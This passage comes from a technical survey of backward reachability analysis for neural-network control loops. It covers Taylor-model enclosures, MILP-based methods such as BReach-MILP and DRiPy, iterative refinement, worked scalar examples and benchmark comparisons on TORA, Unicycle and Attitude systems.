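The true solution is the only trajectory that the operator leaves unchanged. If the operator maps every trajectory in a band around the polynomial into the same band, then the true solution is in the band.

Suppose that the band is ±ε, and write a = u − x², which lies between −1 and 1. At time s, a trajectory in the band is at x + as + e, with e no larger than ε in size. The operator's output then differs from the polynomial by the integral of

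(x + as + e)² − x² = (as + e)(2x + as + e),

which is at most (s + ε)(2 + s + ε) in size. Integrating from 0 to 0.1 with ε = 0.01 gives 0.0124. This is more than 0.01, so the check fails. With ε = 0.02 the result is 0.0146, so the check succeeds and also yields the smaller bound 0.0146. Repeating the calculation brings it down to about 0.013. The rejected guess of 0.01 was in fact correct, as a different argument below shows, but the check combines worst cases that never occur together.

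At the end of the period, the enclosure is

x' in x + 0.1(u − x²) + [−0.0146, 0.0146].

The polynomial is the same shortcut formula, and the interval makes it valid for the differential equation. Adding the next term of the expansion, −x(u − x²)t², leaves an error proportional to t³. Tools can also divide a period into shorter steps and chain the results into a *flowpipe*, a sequence of sets that covers the whole trajectory. *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, by Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, takes this approach.

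### Running time backwards

If u is fixed, nothing prevents the analyst from integrating in reverse. Under mild smoothness conditions two different starting states never meet, so each end state y has exactly one starting state. In 2014, Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám, in *Under-approximate Flowpipes for Non-linear Continuous Systems*, showed how to get the reverse map almost for free. They take the forward polynomial and replace t by −t. In the example, this gives

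x in y − 0.1(u − y²) + J.

The interval J comes from the remainder formula for a Taylor expansion. The second derivative of the state along a trajectory is −2x(u − x²), whose magnitude is at most 2 here, so the error after 0.1 seconds is at most 2 · 0.1² / 2 = 0.01. A reversed trajectory passes through the same states as the original, so the same bound applies in both directions. Chen and colleagues found that computing the forward set and then integrating backward from it was slow and inaccurate, since the second integration starts with all the overapproximation from the first.

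In a neural loop, however, u is not known in advance, because the controller computes it from the state at the start of the period, and that state is the unknown. Mitchell, Chen and Oishi (2012), in *Ensuring Safety of Nonlinear Sampled Data Systems through Reachability (Extended Version)*, note that a loop with a held input cannot be written as ẋ = f(x). During a period, the rate of change depends on the state at the start of that period as well as on the current state.

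Ignoring this can produce a false certificate. For example, the plant ẋ = u with the controller u = ReLU(1 − x) and a period of 1 gives the linear loop x' = x + u from the first section, which sends every state in [0, 1] to exactly 1. If the target is [0.9, 1.1] and states cannot be negative, the true backprojection set is [0, 1.1]. Reversing ẋ = ReLU(1 − x) for one second, as if the controller updated its input continuously, gives about [0.73, 1.1]. This set omits the state 0.5, which the real loop takes into the target in one step.

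A controller that acts continuously avoids the problem, but ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), who study one in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, still do not integrate in reverse. They divide the state space into cells, compute forwards which cells the system can enter from each one, and then follow these transitions backwards from the unsafe cells. The same procedure works with held inputs, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Their example, an aircraft taxiing along a runway, has two state variables.

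### Solving for the state at the start of the period

One solution is to treat the input as an extra state variable with u̇ = 0. Integrating the target backwards for all allowed inputs at once then gives a set of pairs (x, u), of which only those with u = π(x) match the network's output. Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Preserving Control Synthesis for Sampled Data Systems*, use the extra variable to design safe controllers, so they have no network to compare with and keep every state for which at least one input is safe. They also point out that the extra dimensions add less computation than they appear to, because u stays constant and a coarse grid in u is often enough.

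The alternative is to integrate forwards in time and use the resulting Taylor model as a constraint linking x, u and x'. A solver then searches for all x that satisfy this constraint together with u = π(x) and x' in T. Backward methods already use this formulation with piecewise-linear bounds.

We can work out both by hand for the plant ẋ = u − x² with u = ReLU(1 − x), states in [0, 1] and target [0.5, 0.6]. On [0, 1], u = 1 − x.

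- With the reverse model, 0.9x equals y − 0.1 + 0.1y², give or take 0.01. Letting y range over the target gives [0.461, 0.607].
- With the forward model, 0.1 + 0.9x − 0.1x² must lie in [0.49, 0.61], the target widened by 0.01 on each side. This gives [0.456, 0.608].

The true backprojection set is about [0.471, 0.595], so both answers are valid outer sets of similar quality. One more term in the expansion would reduce the error interval from ±0.01 to ±0.001 and remove most of the false alarms.

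*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) applies the reverse calculation to a special case, a collision avoidance system for drones in which neural networks choose one of five turn commands every second. For a fixed command, the motion of the two aircraft is linear in suitable coordinates, so a matrix exponential gives the earlier states exactly and no Taylor model is necessary. Bak and Tran start from near-collisions, go back one second for each command, and keep the states where the network would have given that command. To check which command the network gives, they round the state to a grid and run the network on every grid point in the set. The method found collisions that also occur without the rounding, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that only flies straight. Going through the commands one by one is easy because there are only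 five, but a steering angle can take infinitely many values and so needs the extra variable.

### Taylor models in forward analysis of neural loops

Most methods for combining Taylor models with networks come from forward tools, which alternate between enclosing the controller's output and integrating the plant over one period. A ReLU has no Taylor expansion at its kink, so *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) approximates the network with a Bernstein polynomial, built from the network's values on a grid of inputs, and adds an error interval. The result has the same form as a Taylor model, so it can be used directly to compute the plant's flowpipe. The grid covers all the network's inputs together, which restricts the approach to a few dimensions.

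*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) avoids the grid by passing a Taylor model through the network one layer at a time. Each activation function has a single input, so the method only has to approximate functions of one variable. For ReLU on [−1, 1], the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial is (x + 1)²/4. It lies on or above the ReLU, with the largest gap, 0.25, at the kink. Shifting the polynomial down by 0.125 gives a valid model with the error interval ±0.125. Raising the degree to 4 only reduces the interval to about ±0.094, because polynomials approximate kinks poorly.

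Wang and colleagues compared their tool with six others. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a network of three layers of 64 neurons, their tool verified the property in about nine minutes, and none of the others succeeded. They attribute the advantage to keeping each reachable state as a function of the initial state, while several of the other tools keep only a range. Backward analysis needs the function because it can serve as a constraint, whereas a range for x' doesn't show which x led to which part of it.

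*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, May 2026) introduced DiffReach, a GPU tool that keeps the degree of its polynomials low for speed. The polynomials are linear, with an optional limited set of quadratic terms, and the tool adds the held input as a constant state. It enclosed 100 steps of six coupled quadrotors (72 state variables) in 0.2 seconds. Along the position coordinates, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated trajectories. On a single quadrotor, 42 per cent of runs with a horizon five times longer than in the main tests ended in sets of infinite volume. Splitting the initial set reduced this to 24 per cent.

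### Backward results without a network

Chen and colleagues use their reverse map to compute inner and outer approximations of forward reachable sets. A state is reachable at time t exactly when the reverse map takes it into the initial set, so they substitute the reverse Taylor model into the inequalities that define the initial set. States that satisfy the resulting inequalities for the most favourable value in the error interval form an outer approximation. Those that satisfy them for the least favourable value form a candidate inner approximation, which cannot cross the boundary of the true reachable set. If the candidate is also connected and contains one state known to be reachable, it lies entirely inside the true set.

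They tested nine systems with two to seven variables. For a jet engine model, the inner set was about 80 per cent as wide as the outer set after four time units. For a biological model with seven variables, the inner set was 25 per cent as wide after 0.2 time units, and the calculation took over ten minutes. On the chaotic Rössler system, the method worked up to time 1.5 and failed at 1.6.

In later work on inner approximations, Goubault and Putot's *Forward inner-approximated reachability of non-linear continuous systems* (2017) dispensed with reverse maps. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021) gives more accurate inner approximations for discrete-time systems that also carry over to continuous time. *Inner-Approximating Reachable Sets for Polynomial Systems with Time-Varying Uncertainties* (2018) does compute backward sets of a nonlinear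 differential equation, but it describes them with the solution of a partial differential equation instead of a Taylor model. None of these three methods includes a neural controller.

Taylor models are well established in forward analysis of neural loops. Backward methods for these loops exist when the plant is discretised or is linear under each command. No published method seems to compute backward sets of a neural loop from Taylor models of a nonlinear differential equation, although there is no mathematical obstacle to doing so.

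### Comparison with piecewise-linear bounds

On a short interval, Taylor models are far more accurate than chords. Halving the interval divides the error of a chord by 4 and that of a degree-3 Taylor model by 16. For the sine on an interval of width 1, a chord can be wrong by up to 0.125, while a cubic expansion around the midpoint is wrong by at most 0.0026. To guarantee the same accuracy with chords, the interval must be split into seven equal pieces, with one chord on each.

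Taylor models can lose this advantage on a wide interval. A Taylor series converges only within the distance from its center to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function blows up. For 1/(1 + 25x²) expanded around zero, that distance is 0.2. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) enclosed this function on [−1, 1] with a degree-10 Taylor model and got a range 30 million times too wide. Raising the degree made it worse, whereas piecewise-linear bounds always improve with more pieces. A degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial, which approximates the function over the whole interval, gave a range 1.3 times too wide. Sines, cosines and exponentials have no points where they blow up, so a car model avoids this problem, but a plant with reciprocals may not. Backward methods are more exposed to it than forward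 ones because they begin with the whole operating region.

Taylor models can grow quickly with the number of variables. A full polynomial of degree 4 has 1,820 terms in 12 variables and about 1.28 million in 72, and every coordinate of the next state needs its own polynomial. The amount of computation OVERT needs depends instead on the number of curves.

The choice of bound also determines the solver. Piecewise-linear bounds can be encoded in a MILP together with the ReLU network, but a Taylor model of degree 2 or more turns the plant into polynomial constraints, which a MILP solver cannot handle. Chen and colleagues used interval constraint propagation, which splits the region into boxes and discards those that violate a constraint. This worked for plants with a few variables, but Sidrane and colleagues found that dReal, a related solver for nonlinear constraints, was very slow on problems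 that included a network.

A degree-1 Taylor model is a pair of parallel linear bounds, so a MILP can encode it directly. For higher degrees, an analyst could enclose the differential equation in a Taylor model, widen the target by the error interval as in the hand calculation, and apply OVERT to the remaining polynomial.

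## Computing one backward step and tightening it

Once piecewise-linear bounds enclose the plant, a MILP solver can search for the earlier states directly. BReach-MILP (Rober et al., 2022) does this in two rounds, first without the network and then with it, as in the linear case. DRiPy, from the FABRIC paper (Akinwande et al., March 2026), includes the network from the start and repeats the calculation until the box stops shrinking.

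### The steps of BReach-MILP

The method first runs OVERT over the whole operating region X and all allowed control inputs U. This produces the relaxed plant over X, which relates x, u and x' through a set of linear constraints with binary variables.

A solver then looks for the smallest and the largest value of each state coordinate, subject to

- (x, u, x') satisfies the relaxed plant over X,
- x' in T,
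- u in U,
- x in X.

With n state variables, this means solving 2n MILPs. The 2n answers are the sides of a box that contains the backreachable set.

BReach-MILP now runs OVERT again, over this smaller box instead of X. The method also encodes the network over the box, and the solver again minimises and maximises every coordinate, this time subject to

- (x, u, x') satisfies the relaxed plant over the box,
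- u = π(x),
- x' in T,
- x in the box.

These 2n values are the sides of the outer set. A car with four state variables needs 16 MILPs, eight per round. The first eight contain none of the network's binary variables, so they are easier to solve while the region is still large.

We can follow both rounds in the scalar example, with x' = x² + u, u = ReLU(1 − x), states in [0, 2], inputs in [0, 1] and target [1.44, 1.96]. We bound v = x² with one chord and one midpoint tangent, which over [0, 2] gives 2x − 1 ≤ v ≤ 2x. The smallest x occurs when v and u are at their upper bounds, so 2x + 1 = 1.44 and x = 0.22. The largest occurs when they are at their lower bounds, so 2x − 1 = 1.96 and x = 1.48. The first box is [0.22, 1.48], while the true backreachable set is about [0.663, 1.4].

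Over the new box the bounds become

1.7x − 0.7225 ≤ v ≤ 1.7x − 0.3256,

and the gap between them falls from 1 to about 0.4. The controller now determines u. For x up to 1, u = 1 − x, so the next state is at most 0.7x + 0.6744. This never exceeds 1.3744 and misses the target. For x above 1, u = 0, and the chord reaches 1.44 only if x is at least 1.039. On the other side, the tangent would allow x up to 1.578, but x has to stay in the box, so the upper end remains 1.48. The outer set is [1.039, 1.48], a little over twice as long as the true backprojection set [1.2, 1.4].

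### Encoding the controller exactly

For a ReLU network with M hidden layers, u = π(x) is short for the equations

y₀ = x,
zₖ = Wₖyₖ₋₁ + bₖ and yₖ = ReLU(zₖ) for k = 1, …, M,
u = Wy_M + b.

The network's weighted sums are already linear, and each ReLU becomes the same four inequalities as in the plant's bounds, with its own lower and upper limits on z and its own binary variable d. A given x fixes the sums in the first layer. Their signs determine the binary variables, and the inequalities then allow exactly one output for each neuron. The same holds for each later layer, up to u. The constraints therefore represent the network exactly, and any looseness in a single backward step comes from the plant's bounds or the box shape of the result. The encoding extends to other piecewise-linear activations, such as the leaky ReLU.

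A neuron needs no binary variable if its limits on z have the same sign. If the limits are 0.2 and 3, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and if they are −3 and −0.2, it outputs 0. Such neurons are *stable*. Neurons whose limits have opposite signs are *unstable*, and each needs one binary variable (*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, 2026). Good limits reduce the number of unstable neurons, so they make the problem smaller as well as tighter.

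The quickest way to find limits is to apply interval arithmetic layer by layer. Suppose that x lies in [0, 2] and the first layer computes y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(x − 1). A neuron in the second layer receives z = y₁ − y₂. Interval arithmetic combines y₁ in [0, 2] with y₂ in [0, 1] to give z between −1 and 2, so the neuron looks unstable. A linear program gives tighter limits because it keeps both outputs tied to the same x. If d may take fractional values, y₂ is at most x/2, so z is at least x/2. Since x is never negative, neither is z, and the neuron is stable.

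Linear programs take longer than interval arithmetic. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) therefore uses interval arithmetic first and runs linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still uncertain. BReach-MILP and DRiPy take their network encoding from this paper.

The region over which the software computes the limits matters even more. Tjeng and colleagues checked whether changing each pixel of an image by up to 0.1 could make a network misread a handwritten digit. A check took 3.5 seconds on average when they computed the limits over the allowed changes to each image. Computing them over all possible images raised the average to 58 seconds, and the solver explored about 650 nodes of its search tree instead of two. BReach-MILP benefits in the same way when it encodes the network over the first box instead of over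 X.

Tjeng and colleagues were also able to verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because most neurons were stable for small changes to one image. Far fewer neurons are likely to be stable over a whole operating region, so this result does not show that a backward method could handle a controller of that size.

### Why the result is an outer set

Let x be any state in X that the real loop sends into the target, and let u = π(x) and x' = p(x, u). The network's outputs stay within the control limits, so u is in U, and OVERT's constraints hold for every true transition over X. The triple (x, u, x') therefore satisfies all the first-round constraints, and x lies in the first box. The triple also satisfies the second-round constraints, because the relaxed plant built over that box includes every true transition from it, and u = π(x) satisfies the exact encoding of the network. Each coordinate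 of x therefore lies between the minimum and the maximum that the solver finds, so x is in the final box.

If the solver proves that the constraints have no solution, then no state in the operating region reaches the target in one step.

The proof assumes that the solver returns the true minimum and maximum, but the solver may run out of time on a large MILP. While it maximises a coordinate, it tracks the largest value found so far and a proven limit that no solution exceeds, called the *dual bound*. In the second round of the scalar example, it might have found x = 1.3 and proved that x cannot be above 1.48. If the software used 1.3 as the upper end, the box would omit the states from 1.3 to 1.4, which do reach the target. With 1.48, the box is larger than necessary but still an outer set. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) notes that dual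 bounds can guarantee robustness, while methods that only search for good solutions cannot. A time limit therefore makes the result less precise, but it remains sound if the software uses the dual bound.

### Refinement for linear plants

The second round of BReach-MILP gives a tighter box because it builds the bounds over a smaller region. A third round could build them over this still smaller box. Everett and colleagues introduced this repetition for linear plants in their algorithm DRIP, where it tightens the bounds on the network, since a linear plant needs no bounds of its own.

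Tightening can reach the exact set in one more pass. For the linear loop x' = x + u with the same controller and target, the bounds on the network over [0.44, 1.96] gave the outer set [1.137, 1.96]. Every state in this set is above 1, where the ReLU is stable and outputs 0. Bounds rebuilt over this set are therefore exact, and the next pass returns the true backprojection set, [1.44, 1.96], which removes all the false alarms without using binary variables.

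DRIP also replaces the boxes with polytopes. For a target Hx' ≤ h, it uses CROWN to find a matrix M and a vector m such that

Mx + m ≤ Hx'

for every x in the current polytope. A state that reaches the target must then satisfy Mx ≤ h − m. DRIP adds these inequalities to the ones it already has, so each polytope lies inside the last. CROWN normally works over boxes. To run it over a polytope, DRIP writes every state as a weighted average of the polytope's corners and adds the matrix of corners as an extra first layer of the loop. The number of corners can grow very fast with the number of state variables, so Everett and colleagues also offer a variant that puts a box around the polytope before each run of CROWN.

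On a double integrator, DRIP reduced the excess area of the last outer set, relative to the true set, by a factor of 371 compared with the earlier method based on linear programs. Both took about 0.3 seconds. Adding refinement but keeping the old boxes improved the sets considerably over the first five passes and not at all after that, so the polytopes account for part of the gain.

### Refinement for nonlinear plants

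DRiPy applies the repetition to nonlinear plants. It goes back to boxes, encloses the plant with OvertPoly and solves MILPs instead of using CROWN. Starting from D = X, each pass

1. encodes the network over D,
2. encloses the plant over D,
3. minimises and maximises every coordinate of x, subject to u = π(x), the plant's constraints, x' in T and x in D,
4. replaces D with the resulting box.

The algorithm stops when a pass barely reduces the volume, that is, when

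(old volume) / (new volume) − 1 < α,

or after a maximum number of passes. In a January 2026 outline, Akinwande and colleagues had proposed a similar MILP but no repetition.

DRiPy does not ask the user for control limits. This is useful because tight limits can be hard to obtain, and with loose ones the first round of BReach-MILP rules out few states. Akinwande and colleagues credit DRIP with removing this requirement, but DRIP still computes its first box from the control limits. DRiPy can do without them partly because of the plants it accepts, which have the form

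x' = x + (F(x) + u + e)·δ,

where e is a bounded disturbance and δ the time step. Since u only appears in a sum, no curve or product involves it. BReach-MILP also accepts plants such as a robot whose speed and heading are both control inputs. Its relaxation then contains products of inputs, and OVERT needs an interval for each input before it can bound them. DRiPy could take these intervals from the network's output limits over D.

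Every pass is sound, meaning that the new box contains every state in X that reaches the target in one step. The proof is by induction. The first D is the operating region, which contains all these states by definition. Now suppose that the current D contains them all, and let x be one of them. Since x is in D, its true transition satisfies the plant's constraints over D, and u = π(x) satisfies the network's. With disturbances, x only has to reach the target for some allowed e, and the solver can choose that e. In each case x is a solution, so it lies in the new box. The new box also lies inside D, because the constraints require x to be in D. The user can stop after any pass and still have an outer set.

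This proof covers one step. When a single MILP encodes several steps, each step needs its own region. The two-step problem in the FABRIC paper requires both the earliest state and the intermediate state to lie in D, and the paper suggests refining this problem with the same algorithm. This requirement is harmless in the first pass, because D is the operating region. In later passes, D is a box around the earliest states, and the intermediate states may lie outside it.

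Consider x' = x + 1 with target [2, 3] and states in [0, 5]. The first pass correctly finds that the states two steps before the target are [0, 1]. If the second pass then requires the intermediate state to lie in [0, 1] as well, only x = 0 is left. This wrongly excludes states such as 0.5, which moves to 1.5 and then to 2.5, inside the target. Akinwande and colleagues also describe a hybrid variant that avoids the problem. It first goes back one step at a time, then uses the box from each stage as the region for that stage.

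### Refinement in the scalar example

We now run DRiPy's passes on the scalar example, with the exact controller and with a new chord and midpoint tangent in each pass. Over a region [a, b], the bounds on v = x² are

(a + b)x − (a + b)²/4 ≤ v ≤ (a + b)x − ab,

with a gap of (b − a)²/4.

The first pass starts with the region [0, 2]. For x up to 1, the bounds allow any next state from x to x + 1, so the target is possible once x is at least 0.44. For x above 1, the lower bound on the next state is 2x − 1, which stays at or below the top of the target until x = 1.48. The first pass therefore narrows the region to [0.44, 1.48].

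In the second pass, the bounds are 1.92x − 0.9216 ≤ v ≤ 1.92x − 0.6512. For x up to 1, the next state is at most 0.92x + 0.3488, which is no more than 1.2688, so all these states drop out. For x above 1, the chord reaches 1.44 at x = 1.089. The tangent would allow x up to 1.501, but the constraint x in D keeps the upper end at 1.48. The constraint is needed because new bounds are not better at every point.

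From the third pass on, the region lies above 1. The ReLU is stable and its binary variable disappears, so each pass consists of two linear programs. The new ends are

a_new = (1.44 + ab) / (a + b),
b_new = (1.96 + (a + b)²/4) / (a + b).

| Pass | Region | Gap between the bounds | Resulting box | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 2] | 1 | [0.4400, 1.4800] | 1.040 |
| 2 | [0.4400, 1.4800] | 0.270 | [1.0892, 1.4800] | 0.391 |
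| 3 | [1.0892, 1.4800] | 0.038 | [1.1879, 1.4052] | 0.217 |
| 4 | [1.1879, 1.4052] | 0.012 | [1.1990, 1.4041] | 0.205 |
| 5 | [1.1990, 1.4041] | 0.011 | [1.1999, 1.4037] | 0.204 |

With α = 0.01, the algorithm stops after the fifth pass, because 0.205/0.204 − 1 is about 0.006. The final box is 2 per cent longer than the true set. After two passes, DRiPy's box of [1.089, 1.48] is slightly smaller than BReach-MILP's box of [1.039, 1.48] after two rounds, because DRiPy used the network in both passes.

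The lower end converges to 1.2, but the upper end stalls near 1.4037 however many passes follow. A chord touches the curve at both ends of the region, so there is no error left at the lower end once it has settled. The midpoint tangent is below the curve at both ends by (b − a)²/4. With a = 1.2, the upper end therefore stops moving when

b² − (b − 1.2)²/4 = 1.96.

This simplifies to 3b² + 2.4b − 9.28 = 0, whose positive solution is b ≈ 1.4037. That state actually moves to about 1.970, just above the target, but the tangent gives 1.96.

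A second tangent, at the upper end of the region, cures this. It adds the constraint v ≥ 2bx − b², and the new upper end becomes at most

(1.96 + b²) / 2b.

This is Newton's method for the square root of 1.96. One pass from 1.4037 gives 1.400005. The extra tangent is a linear constraint and needs no binary variable. OVERT already uses tangents at the ends when it bounds a convex curve with two pieces, so the stall occurs only with the single midpoint tangent.

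Refinement can also fail to shrink the region at all. If the operating region is [−1, 2] instead of [0, 2], the bounds are x − 0.25 ≤ v ≤ x + 2, with a gap of 2.25. For x up to 1, adding u = 1 − x gives a next state between 0.75 and 3, so none of these states can be ruled out. No state above 1 can be ruled out either, so the first pass returns [−1, 2] and the algorithm stops.

The true set now has two pieces, from −0.6 to about −0.331 and from 1.2 to 1.4, so even the tightest single box is [−0.6, 1.4]. Splitting the region at 0 and refining each half separately solves both problems. The right half goes through the passes in the table. The left half shrinks to [−0.605, −0.22] in the first pass and about [−0.605, −0.314] in the second. Everett and colleagues mention that refinement can be combined with splitting, although DRIP did not need splitting for its results on the double integrator.

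### The 2026 comparison

In the FABRIC paper, Akinwande and colleagues compared DRiPy with the older method on three systems from the ARCH verification competition. For each system, they trained controllers of three sizes to imitate a model predictive controller, a conventional controller that plans ahead by optimisation.

TORA, the cart with a rotating weight, has four state variables, and its only nonlinear term is 0.1 times the sine of the weight's angle. The controllers have three hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons, and the target is the box in which every state variable is between −0.2 and 0.2.

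The Unicycle is the car with four state variables, and its dynamics include the products v·cos θ and v·sin θ. The controllers have one hidden layer of 250, 500 or 1,000 neurons, and the target is a square 0.4 wide that the car may enter at any heading.

Attitude models a simplified aircraft with three variables for its orientation and three for its rotation rates. Its dynamics contain products of up to three state variables. The controllers have three hidden layers of 32, 64 or 128 neurons, and the target is a small box in all six variables.

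Both methods went back five steps, with all five encoded in one problem (a *symbolic* analysis). Each solver call had a limit of 900 seconds. DRiPy stopped after ten passes, or earlier if it met the volume test with α = 0.01. The older method, called HyBReach-MILP in the paper, used the two rounds described above, and Akinwande and colleagues found its control limits through a parameter search.

| System and neurons per layer | Older method | DRiPy, no refinement | DRiPy, refined |
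|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, 50 | 1.1 s, 0.144 | 1.6 s, 0.167 | 5.2 s, 0.0416 |
| TORA, 100 | 1.1 s, 0.139 | 2.6 s, 0.157 | 5.2 s, 0.0411 |
| TORA, 200 | 1.4 s, 0.144 | 2.5 s, 0.166 | 6.7 s, 0.0416 |
| Unicycle, 250 | 5,501 s, 1,840 | 61 s, 151 | 1,898 s, 40 |
| Unicycle, 500 | 4,981 s, 1,700 | 55 s, 151 | 125 s, 42 |
| Unicycle, 1,000 | 4,740 s, 1,820 | 101 s, 151 | 1,611 s, 42 |
| Attitude, 32 | 1,872 s, 373,000 | 78 s, 25,700 | 1,166 s, 125 |
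| Attitude, 64 | 1,903 s, 373,000 | 91 s, 25,700 | 1,060 s, 125 |
| Attitude, 128 | 2,257 s, 373,000 | 146 s, 25,700 | 627 s, 125 |

Each cell gives the computation time and the volume of the outer set. The volumes mean little on their own, because they depend on the units and the number of state variables. The next table shows the volumes for the smallest controllers divided by the volume of the operating region.

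| System | Volume of the region | Older method | DRiPy, no refinement | DRiPy, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3,617 | 0.0040% | 0.0046% | 0.0012% |
| Unicycle | 7,238 | 25% | 2.1% | 0.55% |
| Attitude | 592,704 | 63% | 4.3% | 0.021% |

On Attitude, the older method rules out only about a third of the operating region, so its outer set is nearly useless for proving safety. Refinement shrinks the set to 0.02 per cent of the region's volume. Because the set has six dimensions, however, the improvement looks much larger by volume than by width. The refined set is about 3,000 times smaller by volume, but on average only 3.8 times narrower along each coordinate. Its average width is still about 24 per cent of the region's.

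TORA is the only system on which time limits cannot have affected the results, since every run finished within seconds. Without refinement, the older method was faster there and its sets were 12 to 14 per cent smaller. This fits the forward results, in which OVERT's bounds were also tighter than OvertPoly's. With refinement, DRiPy's sets were about 3.5 times smaller than the older method's and took about five seconds to compute. Their volume was only 1.6 times the target's.

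On the other two systems, the older method often ran out of time. The reported sets are still outer sets, because the software used the solver's proven limits, but a limit from an unfinished search can be far from the true optimum. On Attitude, Akinwande and colleagues also had to give the older method a coarser OVERT setting because it otherwise timed out. The twelvefold and fifteenfold differences in volume before refinement therefore reflect what each method can compute in limited time, and the older method's sets might be much smaller if the solver could finish.

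The comparison also does not show how well the older method would do with refinement. The proof above works for any valid bounds on the plant, so an analyst could repeat BReach-MILP's second round. This might well beat DRiPy on TORA, where the older method starts with tighter sets and runs faster. The time limit would probably remain the obstacle on the larger systems.

Larger controllers did not consistently take longer to analyze. The refined run on the Unicycle took 1,898 seconds with 250 neurons but only 125 seconds with 500, because the algorithm needed far fewer passes with the larger controller. On Attitude, the largest controller took the least time. The volumes barely changed with the size of the controller, perhaps because the controllers of all three sizes imitate the same expert.

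Two details of the setup affect how far the results can be trusted. The refined volumes come from five-step problems, so they measure outer sets only if the software kept a separate region for each step. The paper also limits the Unicycle's speed to between −1 and 1 in the operating region, but the car starts at about 1.5. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, an avoidance proof over that region would not cover the car's starting states.

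There may be a faster way to solve these problems. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which covers only forward analysis, replaces the MILP solver with a search that runs on a GPU. The search bounds the whole loop with affine functions and, where these are too loose, splits a neuron's input range or a state's interval in two and tries again. It verified the Unicycle in 79 seconds, about 50 times faster than OvertPoly, and TORA in 0.7 seconds, about 800 times faster. It also accepts activations that are not piecewise linear. A backward step could use the same kind of search by splitting the operating region into cells, discarding every cell whose possible next states all miss the target, and putting a box around the rest.

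## How plant error and controller error combine

A verifier that bounds the whole loop with affine functions relaxes the controller as well as the plant. Its result therefore contains a relaxation error from each, and for some plants the controller error makes the plant error worse.

### The errors in one backward step

An outer set can be larger than the true backprojection set because of

- the plant relaxation, which allows next states that the plant never produces,
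- the controller relaxation, which allows control inputs that the network never outputs,
- the box around the answer, which includes states that satisfy none of the constraints.

A solver that runs out of time adds a further error.

BReach-MILP relaxes the plant but avoids controller error for ReLU networks by encoding the network exactly. The method of Rober and colleagues for linear plants uses an exact plant and a relaxed network. The two relaxation errors can compound only if the plant is nonlinear and the method also relaxes the controller. Some methods relax the controller for speed, while others have to because a MILP cannot exactly represent a smooth activation such as tanh or the sigmoid.

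The box adds a separate error, and it can be far larger than the true set even when both relaxations are exact. Suppose the true set is all points in the unit square whose two coordinates differ by at most 0.1. This diagonal strip has an area of 0.19, but the smallest box around it is the whole square. In one dimension, a set without gaps fills its box, so the scalar example shows only the two relaxation errors.

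### A bound on the next-state error

Suppose that the relaxed plant never allows a next state further than ε_plant from the true one, p(x, u), and that the relaxed controller never allows an input further than ε_controller from π(x). Let L be the plant's sensitivity to its input, meaning that a change in u changes p(x, u) by at most L times as much. If x, u and x' satisfy the relaxed constraints, then

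|x' − p(x, π(x))| ≤ |x' − p(x, u)| + |p(x, u) − p(x, π(x))| ≤ ε_plant + L·ε_controller.

Let e be the right-hand side. The solver only accepts x' inside the target, so the real loop takes every accepted state to within e of the target. Before the solver draws the box, every false alarm therefore misses the target by at most e.

For the plants in the FABRIC paper by Akinwande and colleagues, the next state contains the input multiplied by the time step δ, so L equals δ.

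An error of size e causes more false alarms where the next state changes slowly with the current state. Near x = 1.2 in the scalar example, the next state changes 2.4 times as fast as x, so an error of 0.024 adds only about 0.01 to the set. In the linear loop x' = x + u, the same controller sends every state in [0, 1] to exactly 1. If the target is [1.01, 1.2], none of these states reaches it, but an error of 0.01 could add all of them to the set. So a controller that steers many states to nearly the same place is hard to analyze when the target lies just beside that place.

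The bound can also be very loose. In the scalar example over [0, 2], ε_plant is 1, ε_controller is 0.5 and L is 1, so e is 1.5. Widening the target by 1.5 on both sides gives [−0.06, 3.46], and the states that move into this interval are [0, 1.86]. The solver returns a tighter set, [0.293, 1.48], because neither relaxation has its maximum error at every state. At x = 0.293, for example, the plant's upper bound is too high by 0.50 and the controller's by 0.15.

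### How loose control bounds raise the plant error

If ε_plant depends on the range of inputs over which the software bounds the plant, an analyst cannot find e by measuring the two errors separately and adding them up.

The ground robot of Rober and colleagues is such a plant. Its state is its position in the plane, and its network outputs both the speed v and the heading θ. In one second, the horizontal position changes by v·cos θ. Suppose that, over some region of states, the network's true speed output lies between 1 and 1.4 and its true heading output between 0.6 and 1 radian. A relaxed controller that can be wrong by up to 0.2 in each output extends both ranges by 0.2 at each end.

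The plant's bounds now have to cover the wider ranges. With a McCormick envelope, the error in the product of speed and cosine is a quarter of the product of the widths of their ranges. Bounding the cosine with one chord and one midpoint tangent adds another error, which is multiplied by the speed.

| | True input ranges | Ranges from the relaxed controller |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 to 1.4 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
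| Heading (radians) | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Error from the product | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| Error from the cosine | 0.023 | 0.118 |
| ε_plant | 0.052 | 0.230 |

The controller's error also moves the robot directly, by up to 0.48, which brings the combined error to e = 0.71. This is a third more than the 0.53 found by adding 0.48 to the plant error for the true ranges, because the relaxed controller makes the plant's bounds over four times looser.

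*Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit*, a 2026 paper that uses McCormick envelopes to set prices, notes that the envelope becomes exact when the range of either factor shrinks to a point. So if the network always commanded the same speed in some region, the envelope around the product would add no error there, however uncertain the heading.

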